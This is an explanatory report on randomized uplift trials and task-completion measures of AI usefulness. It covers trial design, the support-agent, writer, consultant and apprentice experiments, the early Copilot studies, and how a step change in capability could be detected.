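# Randomized uplift studies and task-completion measures of AI usefulness

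## What these studies measure and what a step change would look like

Uplift studies and task-completion measures are two ways to assess how useful artificial intelligence is for work. In an uplift study, researchers compare how people perform with and without an AI tool. The uplift is how much access to the tool changes their speed, quality or output. For a task-completion measure, researchers count how many tasks of known difficulty an AI agent finishes without a person's help. An agent is a model that uses software tools and takes many steps on its own.

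Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials, experiments that randomly choose which people or tasks get the AI. Companies run them to decide whether to buy a tool, and AI developers and governments increasingly use them to judge whether a model is safe to release. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies, in fields from software engineering to biological risk. The studies they discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer, because access to AI sometimes makes no difference to performance or makes it worse.

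### Why chance has to decide

Comparing people who use a tool with people who don't can give a misleading measure of its value, because the two groups may differ in other ways. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) used records of 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. Engineers who made more use of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, also completed more pull requests, the packages of code changes that programmers submit for review. But heavy users may be better engineers, or belong to teams whose work divides easily into many small packages. Even for one engineer, the weeks of heavy use may just be busy weeks, in which she does more of everything.

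Suppose users of a tool finish six pull requests a week and non-users finish four. If the users would have finished five and a half without the tool, it accounts for half a pull request of the gap, and the other one and a half would have existed anyway. The gap between users and non-users always combines these two parts, the tool's effect on its users and the difference that would have existed without it. The raw data show only the total, because nobody can observe how much the users would have finished without the tool.

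Random assignment removes the pre-existing difference on average, though not in every experiment. If a coin flip decides who gets the tool, the two groups will usually be roughly equal in skill, enthusiasm and workload, and in traits that nobody recorded. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed an experiment on 320 developers at the consulting firm Accenture. Before anyone had the AI assistant, the group due to receive it was already making 3.6 code updates a week, against 2.6 in the other group. Researchers account for such chance differences by reporting a margin of error and, where they have earlier records, by comparing changes in output instead of levels.

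Heilman and colleagues could not randomize because nearly everyone at Microsoft already had Copilot, and taking it away from some engineers would have measured the effect of losing a tool, which isn't the same as the benefit of having one. Instead, they compared each engineer's output across weeks, holding hours of coding and web browsing constant, and estimated 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks of none. They also checked whether an engineer's Copilot use predicted her teammates' output, as it would if shared deadlines raised both, and found almost no link. The study is about as careful as such work gets, but it still assumes that nothing unrecorded raises both Copilot use and output in the same week. They acknowledge that no one can test this directly. An unusually energetic week, for example, would raise both without adding hours at the keyboard.

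### Tasks, workers and teams

Researchers can toss the coin for each task, each worker or each team, and the choice determines what they are able to see.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomised individual tasks. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each one. Because the list came before the toss, nobody could redefine a task to suit the tool. Each programmer also served as their own comparison, so differences in skill mattered much less and a small group could yield a usable estimate. This design can't capture AI's effects on which tasks people choose, or on their skills and habits over months, because the same person keeps switching between the two conditions. It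 also depends on people submitting a fair sample of their work. In a later trial of this kind (METR, 2026), many programmers admitted holding back tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

Randomizing workers rather than individual tasks lets researchers watch habits change. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, meeting and document software. Because people differ from one another far more than one person's tasks do, this design needs many more participants than one that randomizes tasks. If a worker with the tool passes a good AI summary to a colleague without it, the colleague also gains, which economists call a spillover, and the measured difference shrinks.

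Some benefits may appear only when several people change how they work at the same time. Dillon and colleagues found that workers with Copilot spent less time on email, which a person can change alone, but their meeting time did not change significantly. The typical worker had only one close coworker with the tool, but the results were much the same for workers who had more. This suggests that wider access alone would not reduce meeting time and that a firm would also have to reorganise its work deliberately.

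Assigning the tool to whole teams keeps most of the sharing between colleagues within the same study group and lets teammates change their routines together. It also takes more participants to reach the same precision. The Microsoft experiment that Cui and colleagues analysed randomized 616 developers individually and another 1,130 in teams averaging 6.2 people. Those 1,130 developers made up roughly 180 teams, and the more alike teammates are, the closer the data come to only 180 independent observations.

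*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomization to the group within which the effects spread. Researchers can also measure the spread by randomizing in two stages. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) did this to study a chatbot that patients used before seeing a physician. Researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of the physicians to an exposed group, then randomly gave the chatbot to half of those physicians' patients. Comparing patients of the same physicians, with and without the chatbot, gives its direct effect. Comparing the exposed physicians' patients who did not get the chatbot with the patients of unexposed physicians shows whether the physicians themselves had begun to work differently.

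A company that plans to give everyone the tool can still randomize when each group gets it. In this design, called a staggered rollout, the groups still waiting serve as the comparison. One company in the study by Cui and colleagues invited 3,054 developers this way, but some teams got access only six weeks before others. Once the last team has the tool, no comparison group remains, so the study can't measure effects that take longer to appear.

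### Laboratory and field, access and use

In a laboratory experiment, everyone does the same set exercise, so completion times are easy to compare. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, half of them with Copilot. Becker and colleagues object that this exercise is unlike most software work and probably close to code the model had seen in training. A field experiment avoids this problem by studying people doing their ordinary paid work, but researchers have less control over the conditions. For example, participants in the comparison group can open a chatbot in another window. Dillon and colleagues could not prevent this, so their figures measure the effect of adding one particular assistant for people who may already have had another.

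People given access to a tool don't always use it. Cui and colleagues report that 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and 42.5% after two more reminder emails. In the study by Dillon and colleagues, the average worker with a licence used the tool in 41% of weeks. Researchers therefore report two effects. The effect of assignment, or "intention to treat", compares everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. To get the effect of use, researchers divide the effect of assignment by the share of people who used the tool because of the offer.

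Dillon and colleagues found that being assigned a Copilot licence cut email time by 1.3 hours a week, while regular use, defined as opening Copilot in more than half of the weeks, cut it by 3.6 hours. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 gives 0.36, which implies that the licence turned about 36 in every 100 people into regular users. The calculation assumes that the licence had no effect on anyone else. Occasional users presumably saved a little time too, and the calculation attributes their saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is probably somewhat high. For a manager pricing licences for a whole department, 1.3 hours is the relevant figure. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, the "AI allowed" condition permitted AI without requiring it, so that result also measures the effect of access.

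### Time, quality and quantity

Researchers usually measure how long the work takes, how good it is, or how much of it people produce, and these measures can disagree. Output counts are the easiest to inflate. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may lead a programmer to write longer code that does the same thing, or to split one pull request into three. Speed can come at the expense of quality. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer. Quality can also improve with no measured gain in speed, as when a programmer spends the time that AI saves on extra tests and documentation. METR (2026) notes that people also drift towards tasks that AI has made faster, including some they would never have bothered with before, so the hours saved can greatly overstate the value added.

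In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund counted 187 different measures across 45 papers on coding assistants. They could often compare only the direction of the results, not their size, even when studies measured time.

Part of the confusion is arithmetic. The safest common unit is the time ratio, the time taken with AI divided by the time taken without it. The speed-up is one divided by the time ratio. Peng and colleagues wrote that programmers with Copilot finished "55.8% faster", meaning that they took 55.8% less time, so the time ratio is 0.442 and the speed-up is 2.26-fold. A reader who took the phrase to mean 55.8% more speed would calculate a speed-up of only 1.56-fold.

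| Source | Result as reported | Time ratio | Change in time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 55.8% less time | 0.44 | −55.8% | 2.26-fold |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more completed tasks | 0.79 | −21% | 1.26-fold |
| Becker and colleagues | 19% more time | 1.19 | +19% | 0.84-fold |

The conversion for Cui and colleagues holds only if working hours and the size of a task stayed the same. In speed, the two gains are 126% and 26%, a ratio of nearly five, although the reported figures of 55.8% and 26% differ by only about a factor of two. Becker and colleagues subtract one from the time ratio, so negative numbers mean less time, but they loosely call the result a speedup. METR's later "speedup of -18%" therefore means that tasks took 18% less time, or a 1.22-fold speed-up.

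Averaging speed-ups across tasks can overstate the total time saved. Suppose AI cuts a one-hour task to fifteen minutes but doesn't speed up a ten-hour task. The speed-ups are 4x and 1x, which average 2.5x, but the total time falls only from 11 hours to 10.25, a speed-up of about 1.07x.

### Success without a helper

Task-completion measures need no comparison group, because the agent works alone and either succeeds or fails. Researchers measure a task's difficulty by timing skilled people on it. One task in METR's collection, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a piece of trading software, which takes human programmers about eight hours. Researchers can then describe a model by the length of task it can manage, which puts very weak and very strong models on one scale. GPT-2, from 2019, can manage tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, can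 manage tasks that take them about three hours. Running the same tasks on a new model is fairly cheap, whereas a new trial needs new people. But completing tasks alone is not the same as being useful to a person. A model may fail a task by itself and still save an expert half a day on it. It may also pass a tidy, self-contained test but be little help in a large, untidy project.

### Steps, slopes and levels

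A step change is a jump that puts a measure well ahead of its earlier trend at one moment. The size of the jump is easiest to grasp as time, that is, as the months of progress at the old rate that it would have taken to get there. For a measure that grows by doubling, the sum is:

months ahead = doubling time × log₂(measured value ÷ value the trend predicts)

Suppose the length of task that agents can finish has been doubling every six months, and the trend predicts four hours for this month. A new model that can finish sixteen-hour tasks is two doublings, or twelve months, ahead of the trend. If progress then returns to one doubling every six months, later models will also be twelve months ahead of the original trend.

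A change of slope involves no jump at all. The doubling time shortens, say from six months to four, and the measure pulls away from the old trend by degrees. After one year it has doubled three times instead of twice and is six months ahead. After two years it has doubled six times instead of four, and is twelve months ahead, exactly where the step would have put it. Someone who looked only at that date could not tell which of the two had happened. (Steady doubling drawn on an ordinary scale also seems to shoot upwards at the end, which is why researchers plot such trends on a logarithmic one.)

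The uplift may also have been high all along. If a 2026 trial found that workers were twice as fast with AI, they could have been twice as fast since 2023 without anyone measuring it.

Even a large, well-run trial can't separate these cases by itself, because it compares people with and without AI at only one date. A large uplift in one trial therefore doesn't establish a step change. To find one, researchers need enough earlier results to estimate the trend and how much results vary around it, and enough later results to see whether the gap from that trend holds steady or widens. Trials are badly suited to producing such a series. Paskov and colleagues describe each one as estimating the effect of a specific model on a specific population and task at a point in time. Repeating a trial requires new participants, who by then will know AI better. If the model, the tasks and the participants'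 skill have all changed between two trials, the difference in results can't be attributed to the model.

The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes comparing people who use one model with people who use its successor. No one would have to work without AI, which people are less and less willing to do. Heilman and colleagues discount such tests for their own purposes because the tests measure only the improvement from one version to the next, not the whole value of the tool. But that improvement is the right quantity for finding a step change, if researchers repeat the comparison often enough to know how large an ordinary improvement is.

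## Support agents, writers and consultants: the first workplace experiments and their later tests

Between late 2020 and mid-2023, researchers studied three groups of workers who had just received a tool built on a large language model, a system that generates text: customer-support agents, professionals who write as part of their jobs, and management consultants. Each study used a newer OpenAI model than the one before it.

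### Support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. The AI tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during the chat and provided links to the company's technical documents. The suggestions were visible only to the agent, who could send, edit or ignore them.

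The company introduced the tool in stages, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, but did not randomize the order. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, the supplier had only two trainers, and the budget capped the number of users. Managers chose who attended each session. On average, 5% of a team's active agents had the tool in October 2020, and 70% had it by January 2021.

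The managers seem to have favoured stronger agents. Those who got the tool had resolved 2.0 issues an hour before they had it, against 1.7 among those who never got it. Afterwards they resolved 2.5. Much of the 47% gap between 2.5 and 1.7 therefore existed before the tool arrived. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much each agent's output changed after she got the tool, and subtracted the change over the same months among agents without it. When they adjusted only for date and location, the gain was 24%. It fell to 15% once they compared agents with their own earlier output and allowed for the improvement that comes with time in the job. That is 0.30 more issues an hour, or a time ratio of 0.87.

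The method assumes that agents with the tool would otherwise have improved at the same rate as agents without it. If managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high. To test this, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the date when the tool first reached her team, which depends much less on a manager's opinion of her. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 issues an hour, so managers' choices probably don't explain the result. The company had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. The researchers found similar gains there, but they had no record of who was in the control group and had to compare the pilot's AI users with all other agents without AI, which loses much of the benefit of randomizing.

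Most of the improvement was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents, who often handle several at once, completed 15% more per hour. The share of problems solved stayed close to 82%, and customers' ratings barely changed. Output rose in the first month, edged up in the second and then stayed level.

### Why the weakest agents gained most

The effect varied widely among agents. When the researchers ranked agents by their earlier speed, resolution rate and customer ratings, the lowest fifth gained 36% and the highest fifth showed no significant change. The effect also varied with experience, separately from skill: agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while agents with more than a year in the job gained nothing. An agent with two months' experience and the tool performed as well as one with more than six months' experience and no tool.

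Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the tool worked by spreading the best agents' habits. The supplier had trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those by top performers. Its suggestions therefore passed on unwritten practices of good agents, such as asking more questions before offering a solution or calming an angry customer. New agents had more to learn from these suggestions than top agents, who mostly used the same methods already. The best agents solved slightly fewer problems and received slightly lower ratings with the tool, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies.

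The same pattern could arise without any spread of habits, because agents who rank lowest in one period have often had bad luck and tend to recover, while those who rank highest tend to slip back. The researchers plotted the raw output of low, middle and high performers and found that all three groups improved after getting the tool, whereas regression to the mean alone would have lowered the top group's output.

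The tool sometimes crashed, once because an engineer was testing how much traffic it could handle, and these outages made it possible to test whether agents had learned from it. Their chats during outages were still 15 to 25% shorter than before they had the tool, which suggests they had not just been copying its suggestions. Agents who had used it for only a month were barely faster during an outage, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

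This evidence supports the idea that agents learned from the tool, but it is fairly weak. Chats were only 10 to 15% shorter when the tool was working, and it would be strange if agents were faster without it. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during outages may have been easier. The researchers could measure only how long those chats lasted, not whether they solved the customer's problem. Agents who followed suggestions closely may also have been keener to learn in the first place.

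The wording of the chats is consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled agents' messages rose from 0.55 without the tool to 0.61 with it. That is a sizeable increase, given that agents' messages scored only about 0.67 against their own from an earlier month. The low-skilled agents changed their writing more. But a change in what customers asked about could also alter the wording, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this analysis only suggestive.

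The tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, about 14%, compared with 10% on the most common and 11% on the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the tool had few past chats to draw on for very unusual ones. For moderately rare problems, the tool had enough past chats to draw on, but individual agents had not seen enough examples themselves. The uplift therefore depends on the gap between what the tool can do and what its user can already do, so how much the same model helps can vary from a great deal to nothing, depending on the person.

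Weaker workers may also gain more because they accept more help. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, the lowest-performing fifth of support agents followed 39% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth. At the American company, agents of all skill levels followed suggestions at similar rates, so this can't explain why the gap between weaker and stronger agents narrowed there.

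### Writers

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, did randomize. In January and February 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each person did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Each task was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Everyone did the first task without help. Half were then told to sign up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The other half had to sign up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something.

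Participants earned bonuses for good work, and experienced people from the same occupations graded it without knowing who had used AI. On the second task, the group with ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average and the control group took 27. After adjusting for how long each person had taken on the first task, Noy and Zhang estimated that access to ChatGPT saved 11 minutes, or 40%. Average grades, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 4.5 with ChatGPT and 3.8 without, a rise of 18%. These figures measure the effect of access. The effect of actual use was probably larger, because about 80% of the ChatGPT group used it and so did 10 to 20% of the control group.

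Here too the gap between workers narrowed. In the control group, people who wrote well the first time tended to write well the second time (the correlation between the two grades was 0.41). With ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14. People with low first grades improved by one to two points, while those with high first grades did no better. Both groups saved about ten minutes. The control group did the same two tasks, so luck on the first can't explain the difference.

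The way people worked suggests that the narrowing had a different cause here than at the software company. The support agents may have learned from better colleagues, but most of these writers handed in roughly the same machine-written text, so their own ability hardly affected the grade. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited. About half said they edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, mostly moving a sentence or filling in a placeholder. More editing did not lead to better grades, and the assisted work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the graders also marked, so the experiment came close to testing ChatGPT on its own.

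The tasks suited ChatGPT because they came with short, complete instructions and called for clear, fairly generic prose, without requiring knowledge of a particular company or strict factual accuracy. Noy and Zhang expected smaller time savings in real jobs, where someone has to check the facts. Two weeks later, 34% of the ChatGPT group reported using it at work in the past week, against 18% of the control group. These users rated it somewhat less useful than participants had in the experiment. A third of non-users said it was no help in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their firm or customers.

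### Consultants and the jagged frontier

Unlike those two studies, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) included a task chosen because the AI would fail at it. The experiment, first reported in 2023, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The researchers randomly gave some consultants no AI, some GPT-4, and some GPT-4 with a short course of videos and documents on how to use it. Every consultant first did a similar task without AI. Good performance could count towards their bonuses and promotion.

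About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They answered 18 questions, from proposing ideas and dividing up the market to writing a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could give useful answers to questions like these. Consultants with AI completed 12% more of the questions, reached the last one in 25% less time, and received grades about 32% higher. The half who had done worse on the first task improved more, but the better half improved too. This comparison includes only people who had AI, and anyone who does unusually badly once tends to do better the next time, so part of the lower half's larger gain would probably have happened without GPT-4.

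The other half of the consultants had to tell the head of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers adapted the business cases that BCG uses in its job interviews, revising them until skilled people did well and GPT-4 struggled. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial figures and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how to read it. GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand when given the instructions and all of this material, unless someone guided it.

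Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the short course. The article's abstract describes consultants with AI as "19% less likely" to be correct, but their average rate was 19 percentage points lower, a drop of about 23% relative to the control group. They could have ignored the AI's answer and done as well as the control group.

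Several things made the mistake hard to see. The case seemed to consultants about as difficult as tasks that GPT-4 does well, so they had no apparent reason to take special care. An answer based on the spreadsheet had no obvious gap and was well argued. Graders who did not know which brand was right rated AI-assisted recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when they compared only the wrong ones. Consultants with AI spent 18 to 30% less time on the case. To catch the error, they would have had to reread the interviews and work out the answer themselves, which the tool seemed to have made unnecessary.

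The short course on getting good answers from GPT-4 did not help consultants avoid its wrong ones either. Those who took the course finished faster but were correct less often than those given GPT-4 alone, although the difference in correctness is small enough that chance could explain it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary a "jagged technological frontier". AI improves work on one side of it and harms work on the other, and tasks that people find equally hard can fall on opposite sides, even within the same project. Their experiment shows that some tasks fall on the harmful side, but not how common they are, because the researchers picked one that GPT-4 would get wrong. A consultant should use AI freely and accept an occasional error if one task in a hundred is like the brand case, but she needs to check nearly everything if the share is one in five. An industry trial with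 128 workers, published in July 2026, also found that quality fell with AI, in that case on tasks that involved acquiring knowledge.

### Work that people could not do before

The early studies gave people AI for work they already knew how to do. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues instead asked whether BCG consultants, most of whom could not program, could do the work of a data scientist. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks. The tasks covered coding, statistics and prediction, and the researchers designed them with OpenAI staff so that ChatGPT could help but could not solve them alone. The control group received training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, which makes the comparison more realistic than giving that group no help.

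Wiles and colleagues scored the results against those of BCG's own data scientists, who worked without AI. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those who already knew some programming matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but remained well behind them on prediction. The trial began with 986 consultants, the abstract reports 573, and only 487 submitted work. If the people who struggled most without AI were the most likely to drop out, the remaining control group was unusually strong and the true gain was larger, but if consultants who couldn't get ChatGPT to work dropped out more often, the true gain was smaller.

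After the tasks, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it did no better than the others, so they had not acquired the skills that ChatGPT had helped them apply. After practice on tasks that the model could help with but not complete alone, they were also worse at guessing which problems it could solve, because they had become overconfident in it. This makes it harder to count on experience to prevent mistakes like the one in the brand case.

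*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, tested the same possibility on people at the start of their careers. The researchers recruited 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools and randomly gave some of them ChatGPT Pro accounts. Germany has a national curriculum for each apprenticeship, so they could set one task from the curriculum and two that clearly went beyond it. Apprentices with AI earned 26 to 44 percentage points more of the available marks, which roughly doubled their scores. The gain was 26 to 31 points on the two tasks beyond their training.

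Some of the uplift came from people attempting questions they would otherwise have left blank. Among people who handed something in, those with AI also did better. The control group had no internet access, as in the apprentices' official exams. This is a fair way to test what they know, but a junior technician at work would at least have a search engine, so the uplift in a real job is likely to be smaller.

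Unlike the BCG consultants, the apprentices showed some sign of learning. Immediately after each task, they answered four questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI for the task did at least as well as the control group, and better on several tasks. But the apprentices were already studying IT, and questions asked so soon after the work can't show what they would remember a month later.

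### AI in place of a colleague

In the company experiments so far, people worked alone. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied 791 professionals who were developing ideas for real products at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, and either alone or with another professional. With these four groups, they could compare having AI with having a second person, which the earlier experiments couldn't do.

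Individuals with AI performed as well as two people without it, so for this kind of exercise the tool improved the result about as much as a colleague did. A single exercise in developing ideas cannot measure the other things a colleague does, such as carrying out the plan, remembering why the last product failed and objecting in the next meeting, so the finding does not mean that a firm could halve its teams.

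### Whether novices still gain most

Less skilled workers gained more from AI in the early studies, and junior programmers also show larger gains. Similarly, Brosch and colleagues found that AI tended to raise apprentices' scores most on the tasks where they did worst without it. But AI doesn't always narrow the gap between people. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues with small-business owners in Kenya, in which stronger owners profited from AI advice and weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it. Unlike a support agent, who receives a specific reply to a specific question, a business owner has to judge which suggestions fit her own shop, and a weaker owner may find that harder.

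Skill at using AI may matter more than skill at the job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with either AI or traditional materials. Access to AI raised the average result. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained, but the ability to get useful answers from the AI, filter them and check them did. People who were good at this gained a great deal, and some who were bad at it did worse than they would have without AI. Similarly, the German apprentices who rated themselves better at using AI generally gained more, while their earlier schooling made no consistent difference.

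The writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment needed little of this ability, because pasting in the instructions was enough. It matters more when a task takes several rounds of questions or when some of the answers are wrong. AI can therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak writers while creating a new one between people who check its answers and people who don't.

AI can also raise the quality of junior workers' output without making them better at the job. In October 2026, Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* described a three-month randomized trial with patent attorneys. Using AI improved the quality of work at every level of seniority. After 90 days, senior lawyers who had used it also showed better judgment than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it were, on average, no more skilled than those who had not, but their scores varied more, with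 more very good results and more poor ones. Brosch and colleagues add that the quality of junior lawyers' work had improved the most while they were using AI. A firm that looked only at the finished documents would see its juniors catching up, even though AI had not improved their average skill.

The support agents, by contrast, seemed to have learned from the tool, judging by their speed during outages. The two jobs may teach different things. An agent sees dozens of similar problems a week and finds out within minutes whether a reply worked. A junior lawyer may wait months to find out whether a clause was well drafted, and by then she may not remember whether she or the AI wrote it.

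### Whether the gains grew from study to study

The early studies used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in turn, so they may look like a record of AI becoming more useful, which the later studies could extend to 2026.

| Source | AI | Work | Measure | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Tool based on GPT-3 | Customer support | Issues resolved per hour | +15% |
| Noy and Zhang | GPT-3.5 | One short writing task | Time; grade from 1 to 7 | −40%; +18% |
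| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | 18 questions on a new product | Time; grade from 1 to 10 | −25%; +32% |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | One business case | Share correct | −19 points |
| Wiles and colleagues | GPT-4 | Data science | Score against data scientists | +17 to +49 points |
| Brosch and colleagues | ChatGPT Pro | IT tasks | Share of available marks | +26 to +44 points |

Only the first three rows allow a comparison of speed. The time ratios are 0.87 for the support agents, about 0.60 for the writers and 0.75 for the consultants developing a shoe. Differences in the work explain these ratios better than differences between the models. A support agent has to wait for the customer to answer, however quickly she writes. Noy and Zhang's tasks consisted almost entirely of producing text. BCG's consultants had a fixed amount of time and an incentive to do good work, so they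 had less reason to hurry. If the ratios instead reflected a trend in the models, AI would have become far more useful between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and then less useful when the stronger GPT-4 arrived a few months later.

Quality gains are even harder to compare. In percentages, the consultants' grades rose nearly twice as much as the writers'. Researchers often compare results from different scales by dividing each gain by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores. By that measure, the writers gained 0.45 and the consultants about three, nearly seven times as much. But each consultant's score averaged 18 answers, which reduces chance variation and leaves a much smaller spread between people, so dividing by that spread makes the same improvement look larger.

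Even within the BCG experiment, the size of the gain depends on who graded the answers and what they judged. The gain was about 32% when business students marked the answers and about 18% when GPT-4 marked the same ones. It was about 37% when design specialists marked all the questions, but about 13% when they judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas. Only a very steep trend in quality would stand out from differences this large.

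The support study allows one fair comparison over time, because the work and the measure stayed the same. The supplier kept updating its tool during the rollout, so agents who joined later started with a newer version, but they gained about as much in their first month as agents who had joined earlier. The comparison covers only a few months and small updates to one product, so it provides little evidence about the jump from one generation of models to the next.

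The series does establish that AI produced a useful gain before ChatGPT's public release. In 2020 and 2021, support agents resolved 15% more issues with a GPT-3 tool.

The brand case also suggests how a sudden change on one task could be part of gradual growth overall. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model can bring a task inside the frontier. If a later model read the interviews correctly, a single release could change AI's effect from lowering the share of correct answers by 19 points to raising it. People who do only that task would see an abrupt change, but a firm whose consultants do hundreds of tasks might see only a steady rise if those tasks crossed the frontier at different times. To find out, researchers would have to give each new model the same set of tasks, including those the previous model got wrong.

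## Programmers with code-completion tools, 2022 to 2024

The experiments on programmers between 2022 and 2024 mostly tested code-completion tools rather than the chatbots that writers and consultants used. A code-completion tool works inside the programmer's code editor. As she types a line of code, or a comment in plain English describing what the code should do, the tool suggests the next few lines in grey. She presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. She still has to decide what to build, run the program and find out why it fails. GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's Codex model, became available to the public in June 2022. Cui and colleagues report that developers at Microsoft accepted about a quarter of its suggestions.

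Agents have since taken over much of this work. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, date the rise of coding agents from January 2025. Microsoft's engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for several years when the company introduced command-line agents in early 2026 (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*). Company data on agents therefore measure what agents add for people who already have completion tools, whereas the early trials compared completion tools with little or no AI.

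The time a completion tool can save depends on how much of the week programmers spend writing code. Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 for *Time Warp* (2025). The developers spent about 11% of their time on coding, 12% on meetings and communication, and 9% on debugging. Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, and a company-wide security drive may have changed how they spent their time. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites estimates of coding time from 11% to more than 60%, the highest of which includes debugging and reorganising existing code.

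### The web-server experiment

Peng and colleagues ran their Copilot experiment in May and June 2022, just before the public release. They hired 95 programmers through the freelancing website Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to watch a one-minute introduction to Copilot and then use it. The other 50 could use anything else, including web search. Participants had six years of experience on average, and most were from India or Pakistan.

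Participants had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that reads a request for a file and returns either the file or the right error code. It did not have to handle real network traffic. They received a skeleton of the program and could see the twelve automatic tests it had to pass. They earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and only $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, which gave them a strong incentive to work quickly but no incentive to write maintainable code.

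Programmers who finished the task took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, which is the 55.8% saving in time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 21% saving to an 89% saving, or from 1.27 times to nine times as fast. The experiment is good evidence that Copilot helped on this task, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

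The comparison also leaves out everyone who did not finish. Thirty-five people in each group completed the task, or 78% of those with Copilot and 70% of those without. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would have raised the Copilot group's average, and the true time saving would be larger. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than five hours, but the result held when Peng and colleagues excluded them.

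Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub, one at its owner, Microsoft, and one at MIT. They name no outside funder, so the companies presumably paid for the study. Automatic timing left little room for measurement bias, but people with an interest in the product chose the task. Cui and colleagues mention another early laboratory study, by Vaithilingam and colleagues, that found no significant difference in completion time.

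Peng and colleagues also asked participants to estimate how much Copilot had raised their productivity or, for the control group, how much it would have. Both groups answered 35% on average, although the control group had only seen a one-minute demonstration. This suggests that the answers reflected people's expectations of the tool more than their experience with it. The programmers with Copilot underestimated their gain, whereas experienced maintainers in a 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

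### Field experiments at three companies

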